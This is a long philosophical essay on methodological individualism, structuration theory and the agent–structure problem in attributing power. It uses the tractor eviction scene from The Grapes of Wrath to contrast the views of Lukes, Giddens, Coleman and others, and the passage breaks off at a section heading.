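# Methodological individualism and the agent–structure problem in attributing power

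## Power, agents and structures

Power, in social and political theory, is the ability to bring things about, especially to affect what other people do and what happens to them. Theorists have long disagreed about what kind of thing can have it. Many think only people can, along with groups that can act as one, such as a government or a firm. Others think that laws, markets, property systems and social norms have power too, because they determine much of what people can do even when nobody is running them. The disagreement is sharpest over cases where people lose control of their lives and no one seems to have taken it from them.

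Clarissa Hayward and Steven Lukes's *Nobody to Shoot?*, a dialogue between a political scientist and a sociologist, ends with one such case, a scene from John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath* (1939). A tenant's family has worked the same land since his grandfather's day. They borrowed after bad harvests and lost the land to the bank, but stayed on as sharecroppers. Cotton has since exhausted the soil, and the owners' spokesmen explain that one man on a tractor can replace twelve or fourteen families. When the tractor comes, the tenant recognises the driver as a neighbour's son and threatens to shoot him. The driver replies that the tenant would hang for it, and that another man would be driving the tractor long before then. The tenant proposes to go after whoever gave the orders, but the driver says that man has orders from the bank and would lose his own job if he disobeyed. The tenant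 then suggests the bank's president and board of directors, but the driver has heard that the bank has orders from the East to make the land show a profit or close. Maybe there's "nobody to shoot", he says, before driving the tractor into the corner of the house.

The men in this chain have different excuses. The driver could refuse the work, though he would lose the three dollars a day that his wife and children live on. He could not save the house, because another driver would knock it down. The president could make a real difference to the tenants by keeping them on for one more season, but if the driver has the story right, the bank would not survive many decisions like that. Shooting either man would be pointless, because the driver is replaceable and the president is constrained. The reader learns almost nothing about the people in the East.

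The driver may have the story wrong, since he got it from some "fellow" and it suits him. Steinbeck writes that some of the owners' men worshipped the mathematics behind the evictions because it gave them a refuge from thought and feeling. The driver himself lets slip that he might earn a couple of extra dollars if he has an "accident" with a house whose family has not moved out. The scene shows a tenant who cannot find anyone whose removal would save his farm, but the novel leaves open whether such a person exists.

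### Agents, structures and two kinds of power

An *agent* is a person, or an organised group that can decide as one, who is able to act and to act otherwise. Lukes calls the powers of agents two-way. He thinks that someone whose circumstances leave only one course open has no power in the matter and merely passes on what the structure determines. The driver is an agent because he could climb down from the tractor.

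The bank is a harder case. The owners' men insist that every man in a bank may hate what the bank does, and yet the bank does it. That could be true of an agent, since a board can vote for a decision that none of its members likes. It could also be true of something that never had a choice. If the board could have kept the tenants on, the bank is an agent with power over them, and the tenant's only difficulty is that he cannot threaten a bank with a rifle. A court can still fine it, and a legislature can change what it is free to do.

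A *structure* consists of the lasting rules, positions, resources and relations within which agents act. Here it includes the law of debt and ownership, the sheriff and the troops who would enforce that law, the cotton market, the wage for driving a tractor, and whatever terms keep the bank open. In *Structure, psychology, power*, the philosopher Daniel Little argues that individuals wield power using resources that existing social relations give them, such as wealth, an office or control of a newspaper. A person's position therefore determines how much power he can use, but not whether he uses it. Little gives the example of wartime leadership, in which Churchill persuaded the British to make sacrifices, while Stalin used the coercive power of the state.

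Structures seldom make an action impossible. Hayward describes them as fairly durable meanings and expectations, backed by rewards and sanctions, that make some actions exceedingly likely and others highly improbable. The tractor driver points to such a sanction when he warns the tenant that a man who gets a reputation for worrying about other people's children will never get his three dollars a day.

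*Power to* is an agent's ability to bring about outcomes. *Power over* is an agent's ability to affect what another agent does, wants or can do. The tenant had some power to feed his family from the land, though not much by the time of the eviction. The bank had power over him because it could call in the sheriff to evict him. A long enough drought would have ended his power to farm without giving anyone power over him.

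Theorists also differ over what it takes to exercise power over somebody. For Little, a person who exercises power must have the goal of compelling others to do what they don't want to do. Lukes also counts unintended effects and the effects of doing nothing, so long as the agent could have acted differently. The people in the East have probably never heard of this tenant and want only a return on the land, so by Little's condition they exercise no power over him. By Lukes's they do, if they could have settled for less. Many modern cases resemble this one, so a theorist who adopts Little's condition will find less power in the world than one who adopts Lukes's.

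### Who has the power, and what caused the loss

It is easy to confuse the *bearer* of power in the tenant's situation with the *source* of his loss of power. The bearer is whoever or whatever has power in that situation, and the source is whatever caused him to have less power than before.

In *The Grapes of Wrath*, asking who has power over the tenants and asking what caused their loss lead to different answers. The bank owned the land for years before the tractor arrived, and throughout that time it had power over the tenants because it could have evicted them, even though it did not. Then the soil gave out, crops failed, a tractor became cheaper than a dozen families, and the bank could no longer profit from the land. A full account of the source of the loss has to include these changes as well as the bank's decision, and some of them, like the exhausted soil, do not involve agents and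 so have no power. The tractor driver is as close to the source as anyone, since he knocks the house down, but he has almost no power over whether it stands.

The tenants' family history includes a simpler case of loss. Their grandfather got the land by killing Native Americans and driving them away, so the men who had the power also caused the loss. The tenants reason that because he fought for the land, perhaps they must fight for it too, and perhaps people can kill banks. This assumes that whenever someone loses power, someone else has taken it, which is false because people can also lose power through a drought.

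The driver makes the opposite mistake. Since he can't name a culprit, he concludes that nobody can do anything. The tenant refuses to accept that. He says his misfortune is not like lightning or an earthquake, because men made it, so men can change it. His reply holds whether or not there is a culprit, because it requires only that the loss have a social cause that people can change. Hayward thinks people who study power should pay attention to constraints with these same two features.

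Hayward and Lukes use "source" in a different sense. For them, the "subjects" of power are the people under it, and its "sources" are whoever has or exercises it. They find that they largely agree about the subjects but disagree about whether structures can be sources. In the terms defined above, that disagreement is mostly about bearers. Someone could agree with Lukes that only agents bear power and still think that structures are the source of many of the losses worth worrying about.

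### Individualism and the agent–structure problem

In Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*, one of the owners' men blames the bank for the tenants' eviction. The tenants object that a bank is "only made of men". He answers that it is something more than men, and that men made it but cannot control it. Social scientists have debated a version of this question since about 1900.

*Methodological individualism* is the view that social facts must be explained by the actions, beliefs and situations of individuals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism*, the sociologist Max Weber gave the doctrine its theoretical form, and his student Joseph Schumpeter coined the phrase in 1908. The tenants' remark does not by itself commit them to any of the doctrine's several versions, because what a social whole consists of is a separate question from how best to explain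 it, as Van Bouwel insists in *Dimensions of the Methodological Individualism/Holism Debate*.

Alexander Wendt's *The agent-structure problem in international relations theory* (1987) did much to popularize the name "agent–structure problem". Colin Wight observes that discussions of the problem in international relations invariably begin with this article. Sociologists had been arguing about structure and agency for much longer, and Wendt drew his own solution from them.

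Wendt addressed a dispute about states. Neorealists treated states as agents that already exist and whose choices the international system then constrains, while world-system theorists treated the system as producing the states. Wendt objected that both had missed how agents and structures make each other what they are. The same point applies to the farm. The cotton economy limits what a bank and a tenant can choose, and that is how the driver talks about it. But nobody is a tenant without a landowner, or a banker without laws of debt, so the structure also helps settle which agents there are and what they can want from one another. Treating structure only as a constraint on people's choices leaves out that second effect.

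### What depends on the answer

Lukes gives a reason, taken from the philosopher Peter Morriss, why the choice between "power" and "constraint" is more than a matter of words. Morriss asked why people need a concept of power, and answered that they need it to act in practical life, to make moral judgements, and to evaluate whole societies. An error about who or what has power does a different kind of damage in each of these uses.

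The most familiar use of attributing power is moral, to decide whom to blame or praise for what happens to others. If the driver's account is correct, nobody is to blame. If it is wrong, then talk of orders from the East protects people who could have done something, and Lukes thinks powerful agents often use this kind of excuse. The opposite danger is that people who find nobody at fault stop regarding the outcome as anyone's business. Much of the disagreement between Lukes and Hayward is about which of these dangers is worse.

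People need to know who can affect their interests. The political theorist Brian Barry's example, cited by Lukes, is that the CIA needs to know whom to bribe. If a kinder president would have kept the tenants, they should try to persuade the current one or get the bank to replace him. But if any president would have evicted them within the year, they need a change in the conditions he faces, such as a law that delays foreclosure after a failed harvest, or credit on terms that would let them rotate their crops. A useful test is to imagine someone else in the position and ask whether the outcome would change. This is hard to carry out because we can't observe what would have happened in the 1930s under a different board of directors.

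Morriss thought that people judge a society partly by how free its citizens are from the power of others, and partly by how much power they have to meet their own needs. A society can do well by one standard and badly by the other. After the tenant leaves for California, a count of who dominates whom would record an improvement because the bank no longer has power over him, even though he is less able to feed his children than before.

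AI safety researchers have tried to define power precisely enough to calculate it. Their formal measures typically start with a chosen agent and compute how much that agent could bring about in its surroundings. Given a good enough model of the farm, this calculation would presumably capture the tenant's loss, because he is an agent and can do less than before. It is less clear what we could learn from it about the source of the loss, since we might find that the driver, the president and the lenders had gained no power.

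We therefore need to ask whether all power reduces to the powers of individual agents, and whether a measure built around an agent excludes *agentless disempowerment*, a loss of people's power that no individual or collective agent directs.

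## The claim that all power belongs to individuals

When Steinbeck's tenants object that a bank is "only made of men", they could mean three different things. They could mean that a bank is nothing more than certain people and the relations between them. This is *ontological individualism*, the view that facts about individuals and their relations fix all the social facts. They could mean that explaining what the bank did requires explaining what its people did, which is *methodological individualism*. Or they could mean that only the men, and not the bank itself, can have power over a tenant. This last view, *attributive individualism*, matters most to a tenant who is looking for someone to shoot. Neither of the other two views establishes it, and ontological individualism doesn't establish methodological individualism either.

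### What follows from being made of people

Philosophers usually state ontological individualism as the claim that social facts *supervene* on facts about individuals, meaning that the social facts cannot change unless something about the individuals changes too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* gives the example of a football club, which cannot turn into a golf club unless its members change some of their beliefs or their relations to one another. The club exists as soon as those beliefs and relations are in place; they don't cause it to appear later.

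In *Ontological Individualism Reconsidered*, Brian Epstein says that almost everyone accepts ontological individualism, the view that facts about individuals fix the social facts, but he thinks it is false. Suppose a dust storm ruins the crops that secure a bank's loans. By morning the bank may be insolvent, even though the whole county slept through the storm and nobody's beliefs have changed. An individualist can reply by adding the physical surroundings to the facts that fix the social ones. The philosopher J. W. N. Watkins, a student of Karl Popper, included physical resources and environment in his version. Epstein objects that a thesis weak enough to be true amounts to physicalism, the view that physical facts fix all the facts, which is not specifically about individuals.

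Even if ontological individualism is true, it doesn't determine how things should be explained. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that the positions of a square peg's atoms fix its shape, but that its rigidity and width explain why it won't go through a round hole better than a list of its atoms does. Societies may differ from pegs in this respect, but an individualist has to argue that they do.

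Methodological individualism can be true while attributive individualism is false. Suppose a bank's three directors agree to evict a family only if the family cannot repay, the soil will not recover, and the bank cannot carry the debt for another year. Adams thinks the bank could carry the debt, Brown thinks the soil could recover, and Clark thinks the family could repay, but each accepts the other two points. Each therefore opposes the eviction. But if the board votes on the points separately, each passes by two votes to one, and the board's own policy commits it to evict. Christian List and Philip Pettit have built a theory of group agency around cases like this.

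An individualist can explain this eviction completely from what the three directors believed and the procedure they followed. But only the board had the power to evict anybody. Each director could have prevented the eviction, since a single changed vote would have defeated one of the points, but none could have carried it out alone. So the owners' man in the novel could be right that every man in the bank hates what the bank does, without the bank being mysterious.

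Conversely, a theorist can restrict power to agents without being an individualist about explanation. In his dialogue with Hayward, Lukes allows only agents to have power, though he counts organised groups among them. Yet Lukes (1968), in *Methodological individualism reconsidered*, attacked the idea that social scientists must explain everything through individuals.

### Why start with individuals?

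Weber started with individuals because he wanted sociology to understand action, meaning behaviour that has a meaning for the person doing it, and a bank attaches no meaning to what it does. A sociologist may write that "the bank refused", but she has to be able to say what a typical clerk or director did and what he thought he was doing. In keeping with this programme, Weber defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out his own will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. The will has to belong to an actor, but its chance of success can rest on anything, including the law of debt.

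The economist Friedrich Hayek held, in a passage that Lukes quotes, that we can understand social phenomena only by understanding how individuals act towards other people and what they expect of them. This method also covers results that nobody intended. Hayek's example was a footpath in wild country. The first walker picks whatever route looks best to him and leaves a slight trace, which makes the same route a little easier for the next walker, until there is a single path. One can extend the example to a loss of power. As everyone takes the path, undergrowth closes over the other routes, and people lose the ability to cross where they used to. Hayek's method explains this loss from the walkers' choices, although no walker blocked anybody's way.

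Watkins gave the doctrine its strictest form in the 1950s. He allowed that an economist might explain inflation by full employment, but he called this a "half-way" explanation. A "rock-bottom" explanation deduces the inflation from statements about the dispositions, beliefs, resources and relations of individuals, who may remain anonymous. He argued that human beings are the only moving agents in history, and thought the only alternative was to believe in superhuman ones. But hardly any holists (the usual name for opponents of methodological individualism) believe in superhuman agents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the view that societies have causal powers that override those of their members has very few adherents today. Most holists say only that social scientists need explanations in terms of institutions as well as individuals.

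Watkins also thought that people could alter any social tendency if they wanted to and had the right information. The tenant says much the same when he insists that men made his misfortune and can change it. But Watkins's claim is about all the individuals concerned. It allows for tendencies that they could stop only by acting together, so it gives the tenant less comfort than it seems to.

### Elster's mechanisms and Coleman's scheme

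In the 1980s the political theorist Jon Elster revived the doctrine as part of analytical Marxism, a movement that restated Marx's ideas using modern philosophy and economics. His *Nuts and Bolts for the Social Sciences* (1989), quoted in *Methodological individualism today* (2012), calls methodological individualism "trivially true". On this view, explaining an institution or a social change means showing how it arises from what individuals do and how they interact. Elster was mostly attacking Marxists who explained things by their benefits, for example by arguing that the state persists because it serves the ruling class. He wanted to know the mechanism, meaning whose actions kept the state going and why those people took them.

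This demand is useful to anyone attributing power. A bank's benefiting from an eviction doesn't show that the bank caused it, since people sometimes gain from events they had no part in. The political scientist Keith Dowding's idea of systematic luck starts from this point. Detail also helps researchers avoid mistaking the cause. Suppose that tenants near railways lose their farms sooner than others. The railways may have brought the tractors, or engineers may have built the railways on flat land, which suits tractors. A researcher can only tell these explanations apart by finding out what the owners and tenants did.

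The sociologist James Coleman turned the demand into a scheme in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990). A researcher who sees one large-scale condition followed by another should find three links between them. The first condition changes the situation or beliefs of individuals, they then act differently, and their actions combine into the new large-scale outcome. Coleman applied this to Weber's account of Protestantism and capitalism. Religious doctrine gave believers values that changed how they worked and saved, but Weber never properly showed how their combined conduct produced a capitalist economy. Coleman thought this last link was the hardest to supply, because people's actions combine through markets, votes and hierarchies and don't simply add up.

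Coleman also proposed a measure of power for people who trade control over things they want. An actor's power is the total value of what he controls, and a thing's value depends on how much powerful actors want it:

rᵢ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼ vⱼ and vⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢⱼ rᵢ

Here rᵢ is the power of actor i, vⱼ is the value of resource j, cᵢⱼ is the share of resource j that actor i controls, and xᵢⱼ is the share of actor i's interest that he puts into resource j. The two equations must hold simultaneously, and they determine power only up to a scale factor, so one can set the total to 1.

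In an invented example, owners control all the grain, workers all the labour, and manufacturers all the tractors. Workers and manufacturers want only grain, while owners put 0.5 of their interest in grain and 0.5 in labour. The equations then give owners two thirds of the power, workers one third, and manufacturers none. If tractors improve and owners shift 0.4 of their interest from labour to tractors, leaving 0.1 in labour, the workers' power falls to one fifteenth and the manufacturers' rises to four fifteenths. The owners' power stays at two thirds.

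The workers control as much labour as before, and the owners, whose choices caused the loss, gained nothing from it by this measure. So a thoroughly individualist model can represent people losing power without anyone taking it from them. But Coleman's measure tracks shares of a fixed total, so one actor's loss always appears as another's gain, and losses of "power to" that everyone suffers at once don't appear at all. A drought that halved the harvest would leave everyone's share unchanged, even though everyone could now do less.

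### The bank teller

The philosopher Maurice Mandelbaum argued in *Societal Facts* (1955) that nobody can describe ordinary behaviour without mentioning institutions. His example was a bank withdrawal. In Lukes's retelling, a Martian sees one man pass a piece of paper through iron bars and another man mark it, and is baffled until somebody tells him that the second man is a bank teller certifying a withdrawal slip.

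The customer in this scene has the power to withdraw money, and it is surprisingly hard to say what that power consists of without mentioning the bank. It isn't a power over this particular teller, because it works just as well with his replacement. It isn't a skill she carries around with her, since the same signed slip gets her nothing at the grocer's. If regulators close the bank overnight, she loses the power even though her abilities and wishes haven't changed.

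An individualist might try to describe the practice in neutral terms by saying that people behind counters hand notes to people who have previously handed notes to them. But the teller will also pay someone who has inherited an account without ever depositing anything, and will refuse a depositor who has already spent her balance. He may also hand notes to a robber, who has no power to make a withdrawal. To get these cases right, the individualist needs words like "account", "balance" and "authorised", which presuppose the bank. Mandelbaum thought that one could partly translate talk of institutions into talk of individuals, but that some institutional terms would always remain. He did not think that institutions could exist without people.

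Individualists have a good reply to this. Lukes, Bulle and Di Iorio revisited the argument half a century later in *Methodological Individualism, Naive Reductionism and Social Facts*. Nathalie Bulle and Francesco Di Iorio objected that Weber and the economist Carl Menger used social terms freely and never proposed to ban them. On their account, Weber and Menger appealed to individuals to oppose the idea that historical laws control people. Lukes accepted this. Mandelbaum's bank teller example therefore refutes an individualist who wants to eliminate the word "bank", but it doesn't refute Weber. It doesn't refute attributive individualism either, because the power to withdraw money still belongs to the customer. The example does show that she has this power only because of an institution, and that she can lose it through events she has no part in.

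### Lukes's dilemma

Lukes made the case against the doctrine more general by asking what counts as a fact about an individual. He arranged such facts from the least social to the most social. Facts about genes, brain states, aggression and gratification presuppose nothing about society, though the last two presuppose consciousness. Cooperation, power and esteem presuppose some social setting but no particular institution. Cashing cheques, saluting and voting presuppose banks, armies and elections.

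Lukes thinks the individualist's doctrine is implausible if it allows only facts that presuppose no particular institution. The psychologist Hans Eysenck tried to trace political attitudes to the central nervous system, but Lukes objects that one can only identify those attitudes in social terms, and that nobody has shown how to connect the nervous system to the history and economics around them. He makes the same objection to theories that start from presocial drives, such as Thomas Hobbes's. The sociologist George Homans looked for elementary forms of behaviour that all human beings share, but shared forms can't explain why institutions differ between societies.

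If the individualist also allows facts like cashing cheques, his doctrine becomes harmless but, Lukes says, pointless. He has merely "swept" the institutions "under the carpet". They are still there, so there is no reason to insist on talking only about the teller and never about the bank.

Lukes lists power in general, along with cooperation and esteem, among facts that presuppose no particular institution. But the powers people care about, like the power to foreclose or to withdraw savings, belong with facts like cashing cheques, which do presuppose one. Although we can call someone powerful without mentioning an institution, we can hardly say what she is able to do without mentioning one.

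Some individualists deny that they face this choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes their doctrine from atomism, the project of describing people before they have any society and then deducing what they will do when they meet. Hobbes, for example, asked readers to imagine men who had sprung up like mushrooms. A methodological individualist can reject this project and still hold that explanations must appeal to people's beliefs and intentions, wherever these come from. Miller (1978) reports that critics usually attribute the doctrine's appeal to a confused shifting between an implausible version and a trivial one. He argues that at least one version escapes this criticism and still restricts what social scientists may say.

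Individualists and holists disagree partly about classification. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, many individualists count a social role, such as being a nurse, as a property of the individual who has it, while holists count it as a social property. The two sides can therefore accept the same explanation of an eviction and still disagree about whether it supports individualism or holism.

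Lukes came to think that his argument applied to only one kind of individualism. By 2006 he regarded the demand for *microfoundations*, an account of how a large-scale cause works through individuals, as much more defensible, because it doesn't require every explanation to be exclusively about individuals. When Bulle and Di Iorio questioned him, he no longer insisted on a sharp distinction between this demand and the classical doctrine. He still objected that individualists like Hayek and Popper saw how social structures emerge from interaction but largely missed how those structures then shape the people in them.

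### When someone had to lose

Even an individualist who can mention banks may leave out something important, because explaining what happened to each person doesn't always explain the overall outcome. Alan Garfinkel made this point in *Forms of Explanation* (1981) with the example of a class graded on a curve. The teacher has decided in advance to give a single A, and Mary gets it because she wrote the most original paper. Her originality explains why she got the A, but not why somebody got an A or why only one person did. Combining the individual explanations for every student in the class doesn't answer those questions either.

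The same distinction applies to losing power. Suppose a landowner needs one driver for land that thirteen families used to farm. One family keeps its income because its eldest son can drive a tractor, and the other twelve have to go because their sons can't. This explains why each family stayed or left. But if the county taught everyone to drive, twelve families would still have to go. The lessons could affect which families lose their living, but not how many, because that depends on the number of jobs.

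An individualist will answer that individuals also set the number of places. In Garfinkel's classroom this is clearly true, because the teacher chose the curve and could have chosen a different one. The example therefore shows that an explanation must address the right question, and that studying the students will never lead to the teacher. It doesn't show that some facts have no individual-level explanation. The tractor case is harder because there may be no one in the teacher's position. If competition forces every landowner to mechanise, the individualist has to explain the shortage by the choices of many owners, each responding to the others. Coleman's scheme permits such an explanation, but it won't identify anyone who, like the teacher, could simply have decided on more places.

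### Structures that make a cause likely

Elster assumed that a more detailed explanation is always better, other things being equal. Frank Jackson and Pettit challenged this assumption in *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism* (1992). They had developed a model of what they called *programme explanation*, which they illustrated with a closed flask of boiling water that cracks. One molecule hits the glass hard enough to break it. The temperature of the water doesn't hit anything, but it makes it almost certain that some molecule will hit hard enough. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature "programmes for" the crack. The molecule explains how this crack came about, while from the temperature we learn that the flask would have cracked even if that molecule had gone elsewhere.

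Suppose that a government drops a plan to tax profits after a banker telephones the finance minister to warn that investors will move their money abroad. The call changed the minister's mind. But if investors can move capital freely, and would do so, a call from a different banker or a fall in the currency might have had the same effect. The free movement of capital programmes for the government's retreat. Someone who explained the retreat only by the call would overstate the banker's influence, and might think that banning such calls would solve the problem.

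The model also covers factors that never act. Mäki (2003), in *Symposium on explanations and social ontology 2*, discusses this part of Jackson and Pettit's work under the name "resilience explanation". Tenants might pay their rent out of habit for years without thinking about eviction. The threat of eviction still helps explain why the habit is so stable, because it would make them pay if the habit weakened.

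Jackson and Pettit, though, distinguish a cause's *efficacy* from its *relevance*, and on their account structures, as programming factors, have only relevance. *Atomism versus holism in social ontology* (2023) credits them with giving some legitimacy to the idea that structures have real causal efficacy, which goes further than their distinction allows. An individualist can accept the whole model and still reply that only the banker and the minister acted, and that the free movement of capital means only that they were replaceable.

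An individualist who gives this reply, though, would have to deny power to people as well as to structures. *A modest proposal for interpreting structural explanations* (1998) treats the relation between social science and physics as one instance of a problem that psychology and biology share, and objects that Jackson and Pettit do nothing importantly new to solve it. If only the lowest-level causes produce effects, then the minister's fear doesn't produce any either, because it merely programmes for events in his nerves. The individualist needs some other reason for stopping at individuals, and the best available one is probably Weber's, that people can understand what they are doing and choose otherwise.

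### When it doesn't matter who the individuals are

In *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, List and Spiekermann (2013) offer a rule for deciding whether to explain a case in terms of individuals or social facts. They accept that political phenomena result from what individuals think and do. But many different arrangements of individuals can realise the same social fact, which philosophers call *multiple realisation*. If a social regularity would survive changes in the individuals who realise it, they argue, the explanation has to mention the social fact. If the regularity depends on particular arrangements, the explanation should be in terms of individuals.

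Suppose a board of nine directors decides evictions by majority vote, and seven of them vote to evict a family. If any one of the seven had voted against, the family would still have had to leave. The eviction depended on a majority voting for it, which happens in 256 of the 512 ways nine people can vote yes or no, so an explanation that cites the exact pattern of votes includes details that didn't matter. If the vote had been five to four for eviction, each of the five would have been decisive, and it would matter a great deal who they were.

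Individualists reply that "a majority voted to evict" is itself a statement about individuals, though it doesn't name them. Bulle and Di Iorio make this point against Lukes. Weber explained capitalism through typical Calvinist entrepreneurs and ignored their personal biographies, so the fact that a market could consist of different people is no objection to him. In Lukes and colleagues' discussion, Lukes said he was very sympathetic to this point, and added that the individuals in social scientists' explanations are always abstract and exist only as ideas.

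The reply works well for a board, where every realisation is a set of votes. It works less well when the realisations have little in common. Creditors have power over debtors in places where courts enforce loans, in villages where a defaulter can never borrow again, and in neighbourhoods where a lender sends men to the debtor's house. The typical judge, neighbour and thug have different beliefs and motives. An individualist can describe all of them, but he will need three separate accounts, and he can state what they have in common only by saying that default harms the debtor in each case. Elster would probably want to know whether the regularity is as robust as it looks, since a debtor can appeal against a judge but not against a thug. Settling this requires evidence, and the answer may differ between kinds of debt.

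List and Spiekermann's condition is close to the test of imagining someone else in the president's chair. If the bank replaces its directors and the tenants' position stays the same, the law of debt and the price of cotton explain that position better than any director does. Lukes still values microfoundations as a guard against conclusions such as that the law of debt has power over the tenants, because people misapply the language of agency to classes, cultures and power relations, none of which can act. The law of debt can be a source of the tenants' loss, but it could not have decided to let them stay. Calling it a bearer of power as well requires a notion of power that doesn't involve deciding anything. Critical realists supply one when they argue that structures have emergent causal powers.

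## Giddens: structure as something people use

Steinbeck's tenants used the law of debt when they borrowed, and the bank used it to evict them, though the law itself could not have decided to let them stay. The British sociologist Anthony Giddens built a general theory of society around this kind of use. He called it structuration theory and set it out in *Central Problems in Social Theory* (1979) and most fully in *The Constitution of Society* (1984).

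Giddens thought that sociologists had divided into two camps. Interpretive sociologists started from what people mean by their actions and said little about constraint. Functionalists and structuralists started from society and treated its members' reasons as unimportant. Giddens proposed to study practices instead, which are things people do repeatedly in much the same way, such as speaking English or working for a wage.

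### Rules, resources and the duality of structure

Giddens (1986) complained in *The concept of structure* that most English-speaking social scientists picture structure as something like the girders of a building. In this picture, structure limits people from outside, and they act freely within the limits. Giddens instead defined structure as the rules and resources that people draw on when they act, so it enables them as well as constraining them.

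Giddens thinks of a rule as closer to a skill than to a regulation. His model, which he took from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, is a game in which one person writes 1, 5, 11, 19 and another has to continue the series. Someone who understands the series writes 29, even if she can't state the formula, n² + n − 1. People know how to take turns in a conversation or deal with a landlord in the same way. They can do it in situations they have never met, though few could write the rules down. Giddens calls this tacit knowledge *practical consciousness*. He treats a written law as only one interpretation of a rule, and suspects that sociologists overrate written laws and underrate the small procedures of everyday life.

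Rules determine what actions mean as well as which ones people will punish. One of Giddens's examples is the rule that workers must clock in at eight. A worker who breaks it may lose pay, but the rule also helps make the place an industrial bureaucracy rather than a workshop where people turn up when there is something to do.

Giddens distinguishes two kinds of resources. *Allocative* resources give people command over things, such as land, machines and raw materials. *Authoritative* resources give them command over other people, as when a foreman can decide who works which shift. For Giddens, people exercise power by means of resources, but power is not itself a resource.

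Giddens says that structure has only a "virtual" existence, in people's memories and in the moments when they act on it. English grammar, for example, has no location apart from the people who speak and write English. He uses the word *system* for the actual relations between people that continue from day to day in particular places.

His central idea is the *duality of structure*, by which structure is both the medium and the outcome of what people do. An English speaker relies on grammar to ask for the salt, and by speaking correctly she unintentionally helps to keep the language going. Giddens contrasts this with a *dualism* that treats agents and structures as two separate things, though the sociologist Margaret Archer charges that he ends up merging them. Giddens also warns that language is a misleading example in one respect, because English speakers mostly share the same rules, whereas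 people in different positions in a society may not.

### Renewing a wage contract

Suppose a weaver's contract with a cotton mill runs out every December, and she and the owner renew it. Both know, mostly from practice, what counts as a wage, a working day and a resignation. The owner brings allocative resources to the bargain, namely looms, cotton and money, and he has the authority to set shifts and appoint foremen. The weaver has her skill, and she understands her own loom better than anyone else in the mill does.

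They sign because she has rent to pay and he has orders to fill. Over the next year she weaves cloth that sells for more than it cost to make, and he spends part of the difference repairing the looms and buying more cotton. She spends her wages on rent and food. The following December he still owns a working mill and she still has nothing to live on except her work, so both have a reason to sign again.

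The continuation of wage labour is an unintended consequence of what the two of them did, and it becomes one of the conditions under which they act the next year. Giddens calls a cycle like this a homeostatic causal loop. He distinguishes it from reflexive self-regulation, in which people in a strategic position work out how the loop operates and try to preserve or change it. Mill owners might agree not to hire each other's weavers, for example, or a government might set a minimum wage. He thinks the people involved could find out about any mechanism of social reproduction and take it into account.

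No step in this cycle happens because capitalism needs wage labour. Giddens, like Elster, rejects explanations that appeal to a system's needs. He says that to explain such a cycle we only have to know why people take part in the practice and what results from their doing so.

This view resembles methodological individualism, except that Giddens denies that individuals come first. He objects even to calling structural properties "social products", because the phrase suggests that ready-made actors came together and produced them. The weaver wants a wage because she lives where food costs money, and her skill is worth something only where somebody owns looms. An individualist could accept this by counting the rules the weaver knows as facts about her. Lukes would reply that this hides the institutions in the description of the weaver without removing them from the explanation.

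### Power as making a difference

For Giddens, someone is the agent of an event if she could have acted differently and the event would not have happened without her, even if she did not intend it. In one of his examples, a submarine officer who pulls the wrong lever while trying to change course is still the agent of sinking the *Bismarck*. Giddens calls this capacity to make a difference "power" in its widest sense, so anyone who acts has some. Giddens (1982) insists in *Power, the dialectic of control* that power is logically, not just contingently, linked to the concepts of action and structure.

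This conception is broader than Weber's, which requires the actor to carry out a will, and much broader than Little's, which requires a goal of compelling others. Unlike Coleman's measure, it has no fixed total of power, so the weaver and the owner may both be able to do more under the contract than either could without it.

An agent's power does not extend to every consequence of her actions. Suppose a man turns on a light and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler, who runs into a policeman and spends a year in prison. Giddens says the man turned on the light and probably also alerted the prowler. He did not imprison the prowler, because the imprisonment depended on too many events outside his control, even though it might never have happened if he had left the light off.

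How far a person's control extends depends on what she knows and on the power she can mobilise. If the lenders in the East knew that their demand for profit would lead to evictions, and could close a bank that disobeyed, they had much more control over the result than the man with the light switch had over his. The lenders may have had no control if the driver made the whole story up.

Giddens also holds that all forms of dependence give subordinates some means of influencing the people above them. He calls this the *dialectic of control*, where "control" means the ability to influence the circumstances in which others act. The mill owner depends on his weavers' attention. They can work slowly, neglect a loom that is about to jam, or claim to be ill in the busiest week of the year. If he hires a foreman to watch them, he depends on the foreman too.

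If finding and training another weaver would cost the owner ten dollars, he would rather raise this one's pay by up to ten dollars over the year than lose her, as long as he believes she would leave. If a slump puts many experienced weavers out of work, the cost of replacing her falls almost to nothing, and so does the raise she can get by threatening to leave. Giddens acknowledges that how much use subordinates can make of their resources varies greatly from one setting to another.

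The tenants in *The Grapes of Wrath* are close to the limiting case of Giddens's claim that subordinates always keep some means of influence. While the owners needed families to work the land, the families had some hold over them, if only because a neglected crop would cost both sides money. Once a tractor could do the work, the owners hardly depended on the tenants, though the tenants still depended on the land. The tenant in the scene has one resource left, his rifle. He could use it to influence the driver, perhaps briefly, but not to make the owners need him again. So even if Giddens is right, the influence subordinates keep may be too little to protect anything they care about.

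### A worker with only one option

Suppose there is only one mill in the valley, and the weaver has no savings and cannot afford to move. She signs whatever contract the owner offers. By Lukes's standard she has no power in the matter. Giddens disagrees, saying that having no choice is different from reacting automatically, as people do when they blink at something moving quickly near their eyes.

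The weaver signs because she wants to eat and knows of no other way to do it. If she hears that a mill over the hill is hiring and will pay her fare, she may leave, whereas nothing she heard would stop a reflex such as blinking. On Giddens's account, structural constraint works through what people want and know, so people produce the regularities of social life by acting on their reasons.

I think this shows that the weaver acts, but Giddens's definition of an agent also requires that she be able to make a difference. She could refuse to sign, which would make a great difference to her own life but almost none to the mill if another weaver took her place by the afternoon. Steinbeck's driver is in the same position.

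Whether these people pass the test depends on how finely we describe the outcome. The driver affected exactly how the house fell, but not whether the family kept it. Almost anyone makes a difference to something, so we learn very little about how much a person can do by calling her an agent in Giddens's sense. Lukes asks whether someone has power over a given outcome, while Giddens asks whether she has any power at all, so the weaver can be an agent by Giddens's standard and have no power over her wage.

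Suppose the valley once had three mills, all paying the same wage, and two of them closed. The weaver keeps signing the same contract for the same money, but she used to be able to walk out and now she can't. She has lost power, though she has been an agent throughout, and an observer who recorded only what she did would miss the loss.

### "Everyone's doing and no one's"
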